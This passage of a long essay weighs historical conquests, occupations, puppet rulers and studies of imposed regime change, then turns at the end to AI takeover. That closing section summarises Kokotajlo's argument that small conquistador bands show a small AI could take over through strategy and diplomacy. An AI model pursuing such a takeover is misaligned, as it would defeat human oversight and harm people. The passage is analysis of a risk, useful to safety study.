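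Battle and attrition are also hard to separate, because armies wear each other down largely by fighting. Paris fell in 1814 and the war ended within weeks, but the capture looked decisive because Napoleon had lost most of his soldiers over the previous two years.

Nolan's thesis applies less well to most conquests. He writes about wars between great powers with comparable reserves of men and money, and according to Goodreads, he leaves out classical and medieval warfare as different in kind. His argument helps explain Japan's failure in China, but it explains little about William's victory at Hastings.

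### Battle as a verdict

The legal scholar James Whitman offers a different reason why some battles settled wars. In *The Verdict of Battle* (2012), he argues that eighteenth-century rulers treated a pitched battle as a kind of legal proceeding and agreed to be bound by the result. A king could lawfully fight for a province, win it in an afternoon and keep it. *The American Conservative* describes this as a wager in which rulers accepted that chance would partly decide great questions of state. In Whitman's account, the practice ended in the nineteenth century as monarchies lost legitimacy and the public stopped accepting such verdicts.

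Spain in 1808 fits his argument well. Two kings had signed away the crown as a dynastic transaction, and their subjects treated the documents as worthless. Eighteenth-century practice fits less neatly. Maria Theresa of Austria gave up most of Silesia to Frederick after losing a battle in 1742, but she fought two more wars trying to get it back. Frederick fought on for more than three years after a catastrophic defeat at Kunersdorf in 1759.

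A simpler explanation is that rulers accepted defeat when they stood to lose only a province. The two explanations often predict the same behaviour, since a convention is easier to respect when the stakes are small. Either way, an invader who intends to abolish the government or take everyone's land cannot expect the losers to honour the result of one battle. The Spanish and the Mapuche shared no such convention, so the survivors of Andalién did not feel bound to submit to Valdivia after 3,000 men were killed there.

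### Which conquests people remember

The captures of Madrid, Moscow and Washington rarely appear in lists of conquests. Historians treat them as part of French defeats or American survival because the invaders left. Famous conquests are therefore a seriously biased sample for judging what the quick seizure of a capital achieves.

Suppose invaders seize forty capitals within a year of attacking. In ten cases they go on to rule the country for generations, and in thirty they leave or lose it. A reader who studies only the ten famous conquests will find that every quick seizure led to lasting rule, when the true proportion is one in four. These numbers are invented, but Uzonyi's data show how much difference it makes to include failures. His sieges were the most promising way for rebels to attack a capital, and 37 of the 44 years in which they occurred ended without a rebel victory. (Some sieges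 continued into another year, so this is not the failure rate per siege.)

Sudden conquests are also more likely to become famous, because the capture of an emperor by a small band of strangers makes a better story than the gradual purchase, settlement and annexation of frontier districts. A list of famous conquests will therefore contain too many sudden ones. The seven capitals in the table have the same weakness. They were chosen for their outcomes, so the two quick settlements among them do not show how often capturing a capital leads to a quick settlement.

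A quick capture can lead to either a lasting conquest or a failed one, depending on what happens afterward. Cortés captured Moctezuma quickly, but the Aztecs drove him out of Tenochtitlan in 1520. If his allies had then deserted him, people would probably remember him, if at all, alongside the commanders who took Moscow and had to leave.

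## Statistical studies of occupation and imposed regime change

Researchers can avoid relying on famous conquests by listing every case that fits a definition, including failures. Political scientists have done this for military occupations, for governments that foreign states overthrew, and for attempts to kill or capture leaders. Most of them asked whether an occupation served the occupier's interests, or whether a civil war broke out within five or ten years, and did not measure how long it took to establish control.

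### Twenty-four occupations

In February 2003 the US Army's chief of staff, Eric Shinseki, told senators that occupying Iraq would take several hundred thousand soldiers. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, replied that it was not logical to need as many troops after a war as to win it. Edelstein (2004), in *Occupational Hazards*, considered this dispute in light of 24 completed or long-running occupations since 1815. He counted an occupation as a success if the occupier's interests remained secure long after it ended and its gains justified its cost. By that definition, seven succeeded, four had mixed results and thirteen failed.

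Edelstein argues that an occupation usually has to be long to succeed, but that a long one angers the population and tires the occupier. He thinks three conditions ease the problem: the population accepts that it needs help to rebuild, both sides fear the same outside enemy, and the occupier can convince people that it will leave. He codes each condition for each case and compares the outcomes. Of the three, a shared enemy most sharply separates successful occupations from failed ones.

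| Shared outside threat? | Success | Mixed | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| No | 1 | 3 | 13 |

The seven cases in the top row (Italy, western Austria, West Germany, Japan, Japan's Ryukyu Islands and the two halves of Korea) all began between 1943 and 1945. Fear of a rival bloc may well have made people there more patient, but these places had also just come out of a world war, and the occupiers had unusually strong reasons to stay. The table cannot separate these influences.

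Edelstein's data are poor evidence that occupiers do better by attempting more. Nine of the 17 occupations that tried to rebuild a country's politics and economy had at least mixed success, compared with two of the seven that sought only security. The eight ambitious occupations that began in the 1940s explain this difference. Among the other nine, only two had at least mixed success.

Edelstein's data on length also fit his argument poorly. By the dates in his appendix, the median successful occupation lasted seven years and the median failure about twelve. Occupiers may stay longer because things are going badly. Edelstein also counts length against an occupation, which makes a long one more likely to be coded as a failure. An occupation can therefore be coded as a failure even if the occupier controlled the country. Britain protected the Suez Canal from its enemies during 72 years in Egypt,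 but he codes that occupation as a failure, partly because it was long and expensive.

Edelstein leaves out annexations, colonies and wartime occupations whose rulers meant to stay, so Spain in Mexico, William in England and France in Algeria would not qualify. That omission matters because a conqueror who intends to stay has less trouble with impatience at home, and the people he rules have less reason to wait for him to leave. Edelstein's 2008 book covers 26 cases and, according to the Cato Institute's *Occupational Hazards*, reaches the same paradox about long occupations.

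### Does conquest pay?

The political scientist Peter Liberman studied some of the rulers whom Edelstein leaves out. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) he asked whether a conqueror could still profit from an industrial society in the twentieth century, or whether resistance and sabotage would cancel out the gains. He compared a few cases in detail, including German rule in western Europe during both world wars, the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr in 1923, Japan's empire and Soviet control of eastern Europe. He measured success by how much wealth the conqueror extracted.

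Liberman concluded that ruthless conquerors could extract a great deal from modern economies. They could take over factories, tax offices and police forces, and most people had too much to lose to resist openly. The occupation of the Ruhr yielded less, partly because the occupiers were less willing to use terror.

If he is right, an invader can get a large part of what it wants long before people accept its rule. But he had few cases, and the German ones ended after about four years because Germany lost the war, so they do not show whether people would have gone on working and paying for thirty years. The German cases do fit the contrast with Algiers, where the French had destroyed the old administration's records.

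### Civil war after a change of government

*Foreign-imposed regime change* occurs when one state removes another's leader or institutions. In *Foreign-Imposed Regime Change, State Power and Civil War Onset, 1920–2004*, Peic and Reiter tested whether it makes civil war more likely over the following five years. They used a statistical model designed for rare events and controlled for factors including income, political system and ethnic diversity.

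They found that when regime change led to civil war, it had almost always come with a war between states and replaced political institutions as well as the leader. Civil war did not always follow even when both conditions were present. They argue that war damages the state's ability to carry out its decisions across the country, so the new government inherits a weakened state.

According to E-International Relations, civil war was an estimated eight times as likely after a regime change that followed a war between states. Most countries could still avoid civil war at that higher rate. For example, if a country's normal risk were 1 per cent a year, its risk over five years would be about 5 per cent. At 8 per cent a year, it would be about 34 per cent.

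Such cases are scarce, so the estimate depends on how researchers classify each one. When Peic and Reiter switched to another dataset's measure of imposed institutional change, they found no statistically significant link with civil war. They also could not confirm that occupation troops raised the risk of civil war, though governments probably send more troops where they expect trouble.

Another of their checks fits Liberman's argument. They added 15 countries that foreign powers occupied or annexed between 1937 and 1945, and civil war began in only one, Yugoslavia in 1942. But resistance to a foreign ruler need not count as a civil war. Ethiopians, for example, fought the Italians throughout the years the check covers.

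Downes (2023), in *Catastrophic Success*, extends the question to regime changes over the past two centuries. He finds that they raise the likelihood of civil war and of the new leader's violent removal, and do not make conflict between the two states less likely. His explanation has two parts:

- The defeated army may disintegrate instead of surrendering as a body. Its soldiers go home or across a border with their weapons and training, and can start an insurgency.
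- The new ruler has two masters. If he does what the foreign power wants, he angers his own people, and if he does what they want, he angers the power that installed him.

Iraq in 2003 fits the first mechanism, and Manco Inca's two years as the ruler the Pizarros installed in Cusco fit the second. Both mechanisms can operate even when the seizure goes well. A very fast victory may make the first one worse, because more of the defeated army survives.

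In an essay quoted in Washington Monthly's *Regime Change Doesn't Work* (2011), Downes gives plainer reasons: interveners favour some groups and alienate others, usually know little about local politics, and often lack the will to stay. Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn’t Work*, which reproduces part of the essay, says that more than 40 per cent of states that undergo imposed regime change have a civil war within ten years.

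Some of that fighting is part of the overthrow itself. Downes gives the example of Hungary in 1919, where a Romanian invasion removed the Communist government of Béla Kun. Kun's successor, Miklós Horthy, then carried out a "White Terror" that killed roughly 5,000 people. A historian of conquest would count such violence as part of the delay between the fall of the capital and control of the country, though a political scientist might record it as a consequence of regime change.

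### When interveners choose unstable targets

Foreign powers tend to overthrow governments that are already in trouble, and some of those countries would have had a civil war anyway. The 40 per cent figure therefore does not show how many of the civil wars resulted from regime change.

Suppose 200 states are fragile and 800 are stable. Left alone, a fragile state has a 40 per cent chance of civil war within ten years and a stable one has a 5 per cent chance. Foreign powers overthrow 80 of the fragile governments and 20 of the stable ones. In both groups, the overthrow adds ten percentage points to the risk.

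| | Fragile states | Stable states | All states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government overthrown | 40 wars in 80 states (50%) | 3 wars in 20 states (15%) | 43 wars in 100 states (43%) |
| Left alone | 48 wars in 120 states (40%) | 39 wars in 780 states (5%) | 87 wars in 900 states (9.7%) |

Regime change raised the risk of civil war by ten points. A researcher who looked only at the last column would put the increase at 33 points, because that column also reflects the choice of targets, which accounts for the other 23. Even if regime change had no effect, 33 of the 100 targets would still have a civil war, more than three times the rate elsewhere.

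The right comparison is between fragile states that were attacked and fragile states that were not, and Peic and Reiter try to make it by including control variables in their model. Downes also uses *matching*, which pairs each target with a similar state that nobody attacked. Both methods account only for differences that researchers can measure. An intervener may attack because its spies report that the target's army is about to mutiny, and that report won't appear in any dataset on income or ethnicity.

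For this reason Downes also compares successful regime changes with failed ones. Foreign powers chose the targets in both groups, so the comparison removes much of the bias. Some bias remains because a government that survives an invasion was probably stronger to begin with, and that strength might also have kept its country out of civil war.

If regime change causes civil war by wrecking the state, a researcher who controls for the state's strength after the invasion will remove part of that effect from the estimate. The controls have to measure conditions before the attack.

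### Democracy and later relations

Target selection also affects judgements about whether force can spread democracy. In *Forced to Be Free?*, Monten and Downes tested statistically whether the targets of 70 regime changes imposed in the twentieth century became more democratic. They found that sponsoring elections and similar reforms was not enough, and that interveners had little success unless the country was already fairly rich, socially homogeneous and experienced in representative government.

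The Belfer Center, a Harvard research institute, points out that weak or poor states are the easiest to overthrow and the least likely to become democratic afterwards. A low average success rate therefore reflects which countries interveners choose as well as what they do there. The favourable conditions closely describe West Germany and Japan, and with only 70 cases, a few post-war successes can strongly influence the estimate. A country with those advantages might also have become democratic without an invader.

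An intervener might care less about democracy than about having a friendly neighbour. Downes and O'Rourke's *You Can't Always Get What You Want* combined a new dataset with a study of the wars in Congo, and found that imposed regime change damages relations more often than it improves them. In 1997 Rwanda and Uganda helped Laurent Kabila overthrow Mobutu Sese Seko, the ruler of Zaire (now Congo). Many Congolese regarded Kabila as a foreign puppet. In 1998 he told the Rwandan troops to leave, and within days he was at war with his former backers.

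The Congo case shows the problem of two masters clearly, but the average is harder to interpret. States usually overthrow governments they are already quarrelling with, so relations might have worsened even without an intervention. Kabila also ruled a vast country next to two small ones. A weaker ruler who depended on foreign troops to survive would have found it harder to change sides.

### Why governments began to lose to insurgents

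Armies usually beat insurgents in the nineteenth century but often failed to in the twentieth. In *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson tried to explain this change using 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. They recorded whether the government defeated the insurgents or had to meet some of their demands, and tested statistically how this outcome was related to features of the war and the army.

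Lyall and Wilson's explanation is mechanisation. An army that travels in vehicles and receives supplies from distant depots has much less contact with local people than one that marches and takes its food from nearby villages, so it learns less about who the insurgents are. They also compared two American divisions in Iraq and argued that the less mechanised one gathered better information. This adds a cause to Kalyvas's identification problem and suggests that modern equipment could speed the seizure of a capital but slow control of the country.

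The main difficulty is that armies acquired trucks and tanks in the same decades that nationalism spread through the colonies, rebels gained cheap automatic weapons and foreign sponsors, and European voters became less willing to pay for empire. A correlation over two centuries cannot easily separate the effects of these changes. Lyall (2010) tested one possible rival explanation, that democracies fight insurgents badly, and found little support for it.

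Older methods also involved more than contact with the population. Bugeaud's columns in Algeria were close to the population because they were taking its grain and herds. Governments may have won less often over time partly because armies became less willing to do such things, or less able to do them without the world finding out.

### Near-misses on national leaders

Researchers can get around the problem of selection by studying events whose outcomes depend on chance. Jones and Olken (2007), in *Hit or Miss?*, collected 298 reported attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004. They excluded coups, and plots that never led to an attack. In 251 cases the attacker fired the gun or set off the bomb, and 59 leaders died.

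Jones and Olken compare countries where an assassin killed the leader with countries where the leader narrowly survived. Comparing the first group with peaceful countries would be unfair, because assassins tend to strike in times of crisis. In 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded there. Bad weather had ruled out flying to Berlin, so he had gone early to catch a train. In 1976 a grenade bounced off the chest of Idi Amin, the ruler of Uganda, and killed several bystanders. The weather and the grenade's bounce had nothing to do with how stable either country was. If luck decides which attacks kill, the two groups of countries should be alike in everything except the leader's death, including things that nobody can measure.

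Jones and Olken partly checked the assumption by comparing successful and failed attacks on eight features of the countries and their leaders in the year before, such as democracy, war and the leader's age. Only population differed noticeably. Eight independent tests at the usual 5 per cent standard have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one false alarm, so this is no great worry. The weapon mattered more. Guns killed the leader in about 30 per cent of attacks and bombs in 7 per cent, and the researchers adjusted for this.

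Compared with a failed attempt, assassinating an autocrat made a move to democracy 13 percentage points more likely, and the difference lasted at least ten years. Killing a democratic leader had no comparable effect. Successful assassinations intensified small conflicts, and weaker evidence suggests that they ended large wars sooner. The war results are less certain because they split an already small number of assassinations by the scale of the conflict under way.

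These findings are evidence that leaders can matter, but they cannot be applied directly to a conquest. Most of the assassins acted alone, and nearly all attacked in the leader's own country. The attack usually left the army, officials and capital intact, and a successor could take over. Atahualpa's captors, by contrast, chose the next ruler themselves.

### Removing insurgent leaders

After a seizure, the conqueror's opponents are more often insurgents than heads of state. Jenna Jordan concluded in a 2009 study that terrorist groups rarely collapse after losing their leaders, and called the strategy misguided. Johnston (2012), in *Does Decapitation Work?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion by applying the near-miss method. ("Decapitation" is the usual term in this field for removing an organisation's leadership.)

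Johnston criticised earlier studies for looking only at cases in which the leader had been removed, and for counting anything short of a quick collapse as failure. In 90 campaigns against insurgents between 1975 and 2003, he found 118 attempts to kill or capture a top leader, of which 46 succeeded. He compared what happened in the same year after successful and failed attempts. Success made the war 27 percentage points more likely to end and a government victory 32 points more likely. It also made insurgent attacks less frequent.

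Luck plays a part in these operations. In 1916 American agents poisoned the coffee of the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa, who drank at least half of it but became only mildly ill. But the case for treating success as random is weaker here than for assassinations. Raids and sweeps removed the leader in 64 per cent of attempts, and bombs in 29 per cent. A raid depends on someone revealing where the leader is sleeping, and according to Kalyvas, people give such information to the side that already controls the area, so a government might catch the leader because it is winning.

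Johnston found that the estimates barely changed when he controlled for the type of attack. The successes and failures he compared also looked similar in most respects, although the successes came in countries with roughly twice the population. These checks help, but neither accounts for how many informers a government had.

Jordan (2012), in *Article Review 15*, raised other objections. Johnston's insurgents need not target civilians, so they differ from the terrorist groups in her own work. His data end in 2003, just before a large increase in American strikes. She also argued that groups whose leaders escaped are the wrong comparison for judging the policy as a whole. These groups may have lost other leaders in earlier attacks, so the comparison should also include groups that nobody targeted.

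The last objection confuses two worthwhile questions. Near-misses can show what difference an attack's success makes, but not whether a government should attack leaders at all, since most attempts fail and a failed attempt may do harm of its own. A successful attack may also do harm, for example by provoking retaliation. Jordan cites the killing of Yahya Ayyash, the chief bomb maker of the Palestinian group Hamas, after which four bus bombings killed more than fifty people.

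A third study, Bryan Price's analysis of 207 terrorist groups between 1970 and 2008, partly supports both sides. According to Jordan, Price found that groups that had lost a leader were 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end as groups that had not. But only about 30 per cent of groups ended within two years of losing a leader, and the effect had almost disappeared in groups over twenty years old.

In an average year, about 9 per cent of the campaigns in Johnston's data ended. He estimates that catching the leader adds 27 points, which would raise that to 36 per cent. Although this is a fourfold increase, nearly two wars in three would still go on into the next year, so a conqueror who catches the leader of a holdout should expect to keep fighting.

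## Puppet rulers between seizure and direct rule

A conqueror who captures a ruler can decide who rules next, whereas after an assassination the country's own institutions usually choose the new leader. Many conquerors have chosen a *puppet ruler*, a native ruler whom they install or keep in office and who depends on their force. The Pizarros tried this with Manco Inca, who rebelled against them, and with his brother Paullu, who stayed loyal. When this works, orders from the capital reach the provinces long before the conqueror has his own officials there.

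### The trouble with an obedient ruler

An army that has just taken a capital seldom speaks the local language or knows who owes tax to whom, and few people think it has any right to give orders. A native ruler brings officials, a common language and some claim to be obeyed. The arrangement then tends to go wrong in stages:

1. The conqueror tells the ruler what it wants, such as taxes, labour or the surrender of fugitives.
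2. The ruler passes the demands to his officials, and people comply because he holds a familiar office.
3. People notice who benefits. The more faithfully he serves the conqueror, the less they regard him as their own ruler, and the more soldiers he needs to borrow.
4. To win them back, he refuses some demands and builds up revenue and troops of his own. If this succeeds, he no longer needs the conqueror, and he is better placed than anyone else to lead a revolt.

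Suppose a conqueror makes 100 demands a year through a puppet ruler. If the ruler passes them all on, his subjects carry out only a fifth, and the conqueror gets 20. For every ten demands he refuses, his subjects' compliance with the rest rises by eight percentage points. If he refuses 40, they carry out 52 per cent of the remaining 60, or about 31. If he refuses 80, they carry out 84 per cent of the remaining 20, or about 17. The conqueror gets the most from a ruler who refuses fairly often, but has no way to make him stop at the right point. The result also depends on how much people respect the office. If they would carry out half the demands even of a ruler who refused nothing, the conqueror has much less reason to let him refuse any.

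In *The Statebuilder's Dilemma*, the political scientist Lake (2017) describes the same problem in modern interventions as a trade-off between a ruler's loyalty to the foreign power and his legitimacy at home. A state will pay to rebuild a distant country only if it cares about that country's future policies, so it promotes leaders who share its preferences. The task therefore gets harder the more the intervener has at stake, according to the Munk School's *The Statebuilder's Dilemma*, a summary of Lake's argument. Lake makes an exception for cases such as West Germany and Japan after 1945, where the population wanted much the same policies as the occupier. Downes makes a similar point when he argues that an imposed ruler has two masters.

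After 2001, Afghanistan had first a more independent president and then a more compliant one. According to an essay from IGCC, a University of California research institute, Hamid Karzai diverted Western aid to buy support among Afghans, while his successor, Ashraf Ghani, had spent most of his career abroad and was much closer to what Washington wanted. The essay claims that the Obama administration pushed Karzai out, but this overstates the administration's role, since the Afghan constitution barred him from a third term. Neither man built a government that could survive without American support, so the comparison does not show that more independence would have saved the Afghan government.

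### The governors of Mexico City

After Tenochtitlan surrendered, Cortés put Tlacotzin, formerly the second-highest official of the Aztec state, in charge of repopulating the city. Cuauhtémoc remained the nominal ruler but was in Spanish custody. In October 1524 Cortés took both men on an expedition to Honduras. The next year he hanged Cuauhtémoc for an alleged plot and made Tlacotzin ruler in his place. Tlacotzin died on the way home. The next two governors had no claim to the throne by birth. In about 1538 Viceroy Mendoza gave the post to Huanitzin, a nephew of Moctezuma, and members of the old dynasty held it until 1565.

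These governors collected tribute, supplied labour for Spanish building projects and judged minor disputes. Huanitzin's successor led men from the city to fight on the Spanish side in the Mixtón War. In 1564, after the Spanish imposed a heavier tribute, people rioted against their own governor, Luis de Santa María Cipactzin, as the mechanism would predict. He died the following year and his family lost the post. But the Spanish kept appointing native governors, and the city did not revolt.

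These men belonged to a wider system, the encomienda, which granted native labour and tribute to Spanish holders. Garfias and Sellars (2017) classify it as indirect rule and say that Spain used it to establish control quickly. The holders relied in turn on native lords to deliver the labour and tribute. The crown took back power from the holders only gradually, over the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Garfias and Sellars connect that change to the collapse of the native population, which affected both the threat of rebellion and local elites' incentives to resist centralisation.

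### Kabul, Mexico and Nanjing

Shah Shuja had been king of Afghanistan from 1803 to 1809 and then lived in exile, mostly on a British pension. In 1839 a British army from India put him back on the throne in Kabul in place of Dost Mohammad Khan, whom the British suspected of favouring Russia. The British had promised to leave once Shah Shuja was secure, but they stayed because he never was. British officers became involved in his taxes and his army, and Afghans could see that he could not send the British home.

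For two years the British also paid tribal chiefs to keep the mountain passes open. In the autumn of 1841 they cut the payments to save money, and the eastern Ghilzai tribes closed the road to India. Kabul revolted in November. About 4,500 soldiers and 12,000 camp followers left the city in January 1842, and almost all died or were captured within about a week. Shuja stayed behind in his fortress and tried to present himself as a leader of the resistance, but assassins killed him that April. The British returned in the autumn, burned part of Kabul and left, and Dost Mohammad took back his throne.

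The French installed Maximilian, an Austrian archduke, as emperor of Mexico in 1864. As a foreigner, he brought neither local officials nor a claim to the throne that most Mexicans recognised. Mexican conservatives had invited him, but he alienated many of them by refusing to return the Church's confiscated property. He also failed to win over the liberals, who already had a president, Benito Juárez. In October 1865 he ordered the execution of captured republican fighters as bandits. The last French troops left in March 1867. Republican soldiers captured Maximilian two months later and shot him in June.

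Wang Jingwei had much better credentials, as a former head of the Chinese government and a rival of Chiang Kai-shek for the leadership of the Nationalist party. He left the wartime capital, Chongqing, in December 1938, hoping to negotiate a tolerable peace with Japan, and in March 1940 he became head of a new government in Nanjing. Japan waited until November to recognise it because some of its officials still hoped for a deal with Chiang. By then two of Wang's colleagues had deserted him and published the terms Japan was demanding, which made it hard to present him as the man who would get the Japanese to withdraw.

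Wang's government had ministries, a currency and several hundred thousand soldiers, but it governed only where the Japanese army was, and north China had a separate administration. Wang died in 1944, and his government dissolved itself when Japan surrendered the next year. American forces did the most to defeat Japan, so the government's collapse is weak evidence about how long Chinese people would have tolerated it if Japan had won.

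| Ruler | Standing before the conqueror chose him | Rival at large | Conqueror's forces | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governors of Mexico City, from 1525 | Senior officials, later the old dynasty | None in the city | Settled in the country | The post became part of colonial government |
| Shah Shuja, 1839–42 | Former king, 30 years in exile | Dost Mohammad, then his son Akbar Khan | A garrison that meant to leave | Killed after the garrison left |
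| Maximilian, 1864–67 | None in Mexico | Juárez | Withdrew by March 1867 | Captured and shot |
| Wang Jingwei, 1940–44 | Former head of government | Chiang Kai-shek | Stayed until Japan's defeat | Government dissolved in 1945 |

In the three failures, people who disliked the puppet could support a rival who was still free and had an army. The residents of Mexico City had no such alternative after 1525. But a free rival does not always topple a puppet. Paullu Inca kept his position in Cusco for over a decade while Manco and then Manco's son ruled in Vilcabamba.

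The expected length of the occupation probably mattered as much. An Afghan chief in 1840 knew that the British wanted to go home, and that anyone who had served Shuja would then have to answer to his enemies. The Spanish in Mexico were building houses, a sign that they meant to stay. They also demanded less of their appointed governors than the other conquerors did of theirs. Huanitzin governed one city and collected tribute through districts that had paid it before, while Wang was supposed to make peace on behalf of a country that was still fighting. Because the only success in the table had every advantage, the table cannot show which one was decisive.

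### Where conquerors can find a puppet

A conqueror can govern through a native ruler only where someone already rules. In *An Institutional Theory of Direct and Indirect Rule*, Gerring, Ziblatt, Van Gorp and colleagues (2011) place rule over a weaker territory on a scale from direct to indirect, according to how much authority the dominant power delegates. They argue that it delegates more where the territory already has a developed state, because that state can carry out what the dominant power wants. Where no such institutions exist, the dominant power has to build its own.

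This shows how the hierarchy hypothesis would work in practice. The Spanish could crown an Inca in Cusco, but the Mapuche had no equivalent post for them to fill. It also makes the French decision to deport Algeria's Turkish officials look more damaging to France.

Indirect rule may also be temporary. *On the Origins of Direct Rule*, a study of armed groups and village chiefs in eastern Congo, finds that groups rule more indirectly where the chief's power over the villagers is greater relative to their own. Under indirect rule, the chief collects taxes for the group, judges disputes and tells people to accept its authority. Over time the group collects more taxes itself and replaces the chief as judge. The study concludes that indirect rule suits newcomers who lack information or legitimacy, and that they drop it once they have learned enough to rule without local elites.

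That sequence resembles what happened in colonial Mexico, though the Congolese groups govern villages and have nothing like a viceroy or a treasury fleet. It also suggests that a puppet ruler might withhold help, because once a chief has taught the newcomers how to tax his village, they can replace him.

### Vichy and the German zone

If conquerors use native rulers mainly in countries with strong states, comparing puppet rule with direct rule partly means comparing strong states with weak ones. To avoid this problem, Ferwerda and Miller (2014), in *Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule*, studied wartime France, where chance had decided which kind of rule people got. After the armistice of June 1940, the German army occupied the north and the Atlantic coast and left the rest to a French government at Vichy under Marshal Philippe Pétain. A *line of demarcation* separated the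 two zones.

Ferwerda and Miller argue that the exact course of the line the Germans drew through France was locally arbitrary, although the overall division was not random. A *commune* (the smallest French municipality) just inside the German zone was therefore, they argue, much like one just outside it. They compared sabotage and armed attacks in communes on either side, within certain distances of the line, mostly 10 to 25 kilometres, in the departments of Charente, Cher, Saône-et-Loire and Vienne. Economists call this a *regression discontinuity* design. They dropped communes that the line crossed because they couldn't tell on which side an attack had taken place.

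They found significantly less resistance on the Vichy side and concluded that handing authority to a native government had reduced it. They attribute this to *co-optation*. Political groups that shared in the Vichy government had less reason to fight, and resistance was stronger where excluded groups dominated.

Kocher and Monteiro (2016) argue in *Lines of Demarcation* that the comparison between the German and Vichy zones reflects differences in their railways. Three days before the armistice talks, Hitler gave his generals seven guidelines. Only one concerned the shape of the zones, and it called for keeping certain connections across central France and down to the Spanish border in German hands. These connections were almost certainly the double-track main railway lines. Near the line of demarcation, the German side had 2.5 to 4 times as many kilometres of double-track railway as the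 Vichy side.

At least two-thirds of the sabotage was against railways. Only 17 per cent of the communes in the four departments had a double-track line, but 78 per cent of the attacks took place in those communes, about 17 times as many per commune as elsewhere.

Kocher and Monteiro repeated their tests with Ferwerda and Miller's figures for sabotage. The table shows communes within 10 kilometres of the line. The numbers of communes and the overall averages are calculated from the averages they print.

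| | German zone | Vichy zone |
|---|---|---|
| Communes with a double-track railway | 53 | 18 |
| Attacks in each such commune, on average | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Communes without one | 106 | 131 |
| Attacks in each such commune, on average | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Attacks per commune, all communes | 1.02 | 0.40 |

Overall, communes in the German zone had more than twice as many attacks as those in the Vichy zone, but among communes of the same type, the zones were nearly equal. If the German zone had kept its own railways but had the Vichy zone's attack rate for each type of commune, it would still have averaged 0.93 attacks per commune, so railways account for about 86 per cent of the gap.

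The timing also casts doubt on the original conclusion. German troops moved into the Vichy zone in November 1942 and dismantled the demarcation line in early 1943. Of 686 acts of sabotage with complete dates, only 32 came before that. More than half of the recorded events followed the Allied landings in Normandy in June 1944, when resistance groups were attacking railways to slow German reinforcements. A group based on the Vichy side could easily travel a few kilometres across to reach a main railway line.

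Ferwerda and Miller replied in 2015 that local commanders and later negotiations had moved the line for many different reasons, and that resistance groups were locally rooted and had formed long before the landings. In new tests that controlled for the total length of railway in each commune, counting double track twice, they still found significantly more railway sabotage in the German zone.

Kocher and Monteiro accept that the groups were mostly local but think this is irrelevant. They object that the new control treats a double-track trunk line as worth twice as much as a branch line between two small towns, when it might be worth many times more. The control therefore understates the importance of the railways that mattered. Ferwerda and Miller had also switched from all sabotage to railway sabotage alone. The difference between the zones in attacks per kilometre of multiple-track railway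 was not statistically significant at any distance.

The critics have the stronger case. Even if the line ended up beside the railways by accident, the communes on its two sides were not alike. But the critics' tests do not rule out an effect of Vichy's authority. In the comparison of railway communes within 10 kilometres of the line, the margin of error is more than two attacks either way and the averages are under three, so the tests could miss a large effect. *Lines of Demarcation* argues more generally that a natural experiment is only as good as the historical research showing how people came to be on one side or the other.

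Kocher and Monteiro's other work on France suggests different influences on resistance. Preliminary results in the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Political Violence during the German Occupation of France 1940-44* connect both German repression and French resistance to the local strength of the far left and far right. *Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance*, which they wrote with Adria Lawrence, points out that nationalists ran the Vichy government and chose to collaborate. A conqueror can therefore look for a puppet ruler among people who do not admire it.

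### Venezuela and Iran in 2026

On 3 January 2026 American forces raided Caracas, captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York, where he pleaded not guilty to drug and weapons charges. President Trump said the United States would run the country for the time being, but it left no occupying army in Caracas. Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president within days, and the existing ministries, courts and armed forces stayed in place. In the following weeks her government released some political prisoners and changed the oil law to give private companies a larger role.

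Rodríguez only partly fits the definition of a puppet. She was already next in line for the presidency, and the United States pressured her through the threat of another attack and its control over oil sales. Keeping the administration in place avoided a collapse like the one that followed the invasion of Iraq. It also left the people who had run the country for Maduro in charge of its police and army.

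Her early concessions are weak evidence of how long such an arrangement can last. Manco Inca cooperated with the Spanish for a little over two years before he besieged Cusco, and Shah Shuja had been back in Kabul for about as long when the city revolted. By October 2026, only nine months had passed since Maduro's capture.

The United States and Israel did not get to choose Iran's new ruler after their strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026. In early March the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that selects the leader, chose his son Mojtaba. The Islamic Republic had a procedure for replacing its leader, and the attackers had no troops in Tehran to interfere with it.

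### Is a country under a puppet conquered?

A conquest is arguably complete once people obey the conqueror's orders, no matter who issues them. If conquest required direct rule, almost no empire would have completed one.

A puppet ruler can stop obeying all at once, so installing one is a poor test of whether a conquest is complete. By that test, the conquest of Peru was complete at Manco's coronation, thirteen months after Cajamarca, and came undone in 1536. A better test is whether the conqueror can replace the ruler and have people obey the replacement. The Spanish in Mexico City did this several times between 1525 and 1538, with men of quite different standing. Tribute and labour continued each time, so Spanish control no longer depended on who held the office.

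The British could not have done the same in Kabul in 1841, and neither could the French in Mexico, where a large part of the country already obeyed Juárez. In occupied China, Wang's deputy succeeded him in 1944 without any crisis, but neither man controlled enough of the country for the succession to prove much. The test has to apply to the whole territory the conqueror claims.

Under this rule, a period of puppet rule counts towards the lag until the conqueror has survived at least one change of ruler. The rule does not apply to Venezuela in 2026, because the United States was trying to get particular things from a government it did not claim to own. Granting an oil concession does not make a country a province of another.

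## What the conquests imply for fast and gradual AI takeover

Kokotajlo's 2020 essay on AI takeover relies mainly on the cases of conquerors who ruled through native kings and fought alongside native armies. Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, and Pizarro entered Inca territory with 168. The third conqueror, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, usually had about a thousand European soldiers. He captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean and by 1513 had completed a plan that dated from 1506.

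None of these men had an overwhelming technological advantage, and all of them quarrelled with their own side. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He therefore guesses that the conquistadors also had better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from earlier conquests. He concludes that a small AI taking over the world is less implausible than people sometimes think.

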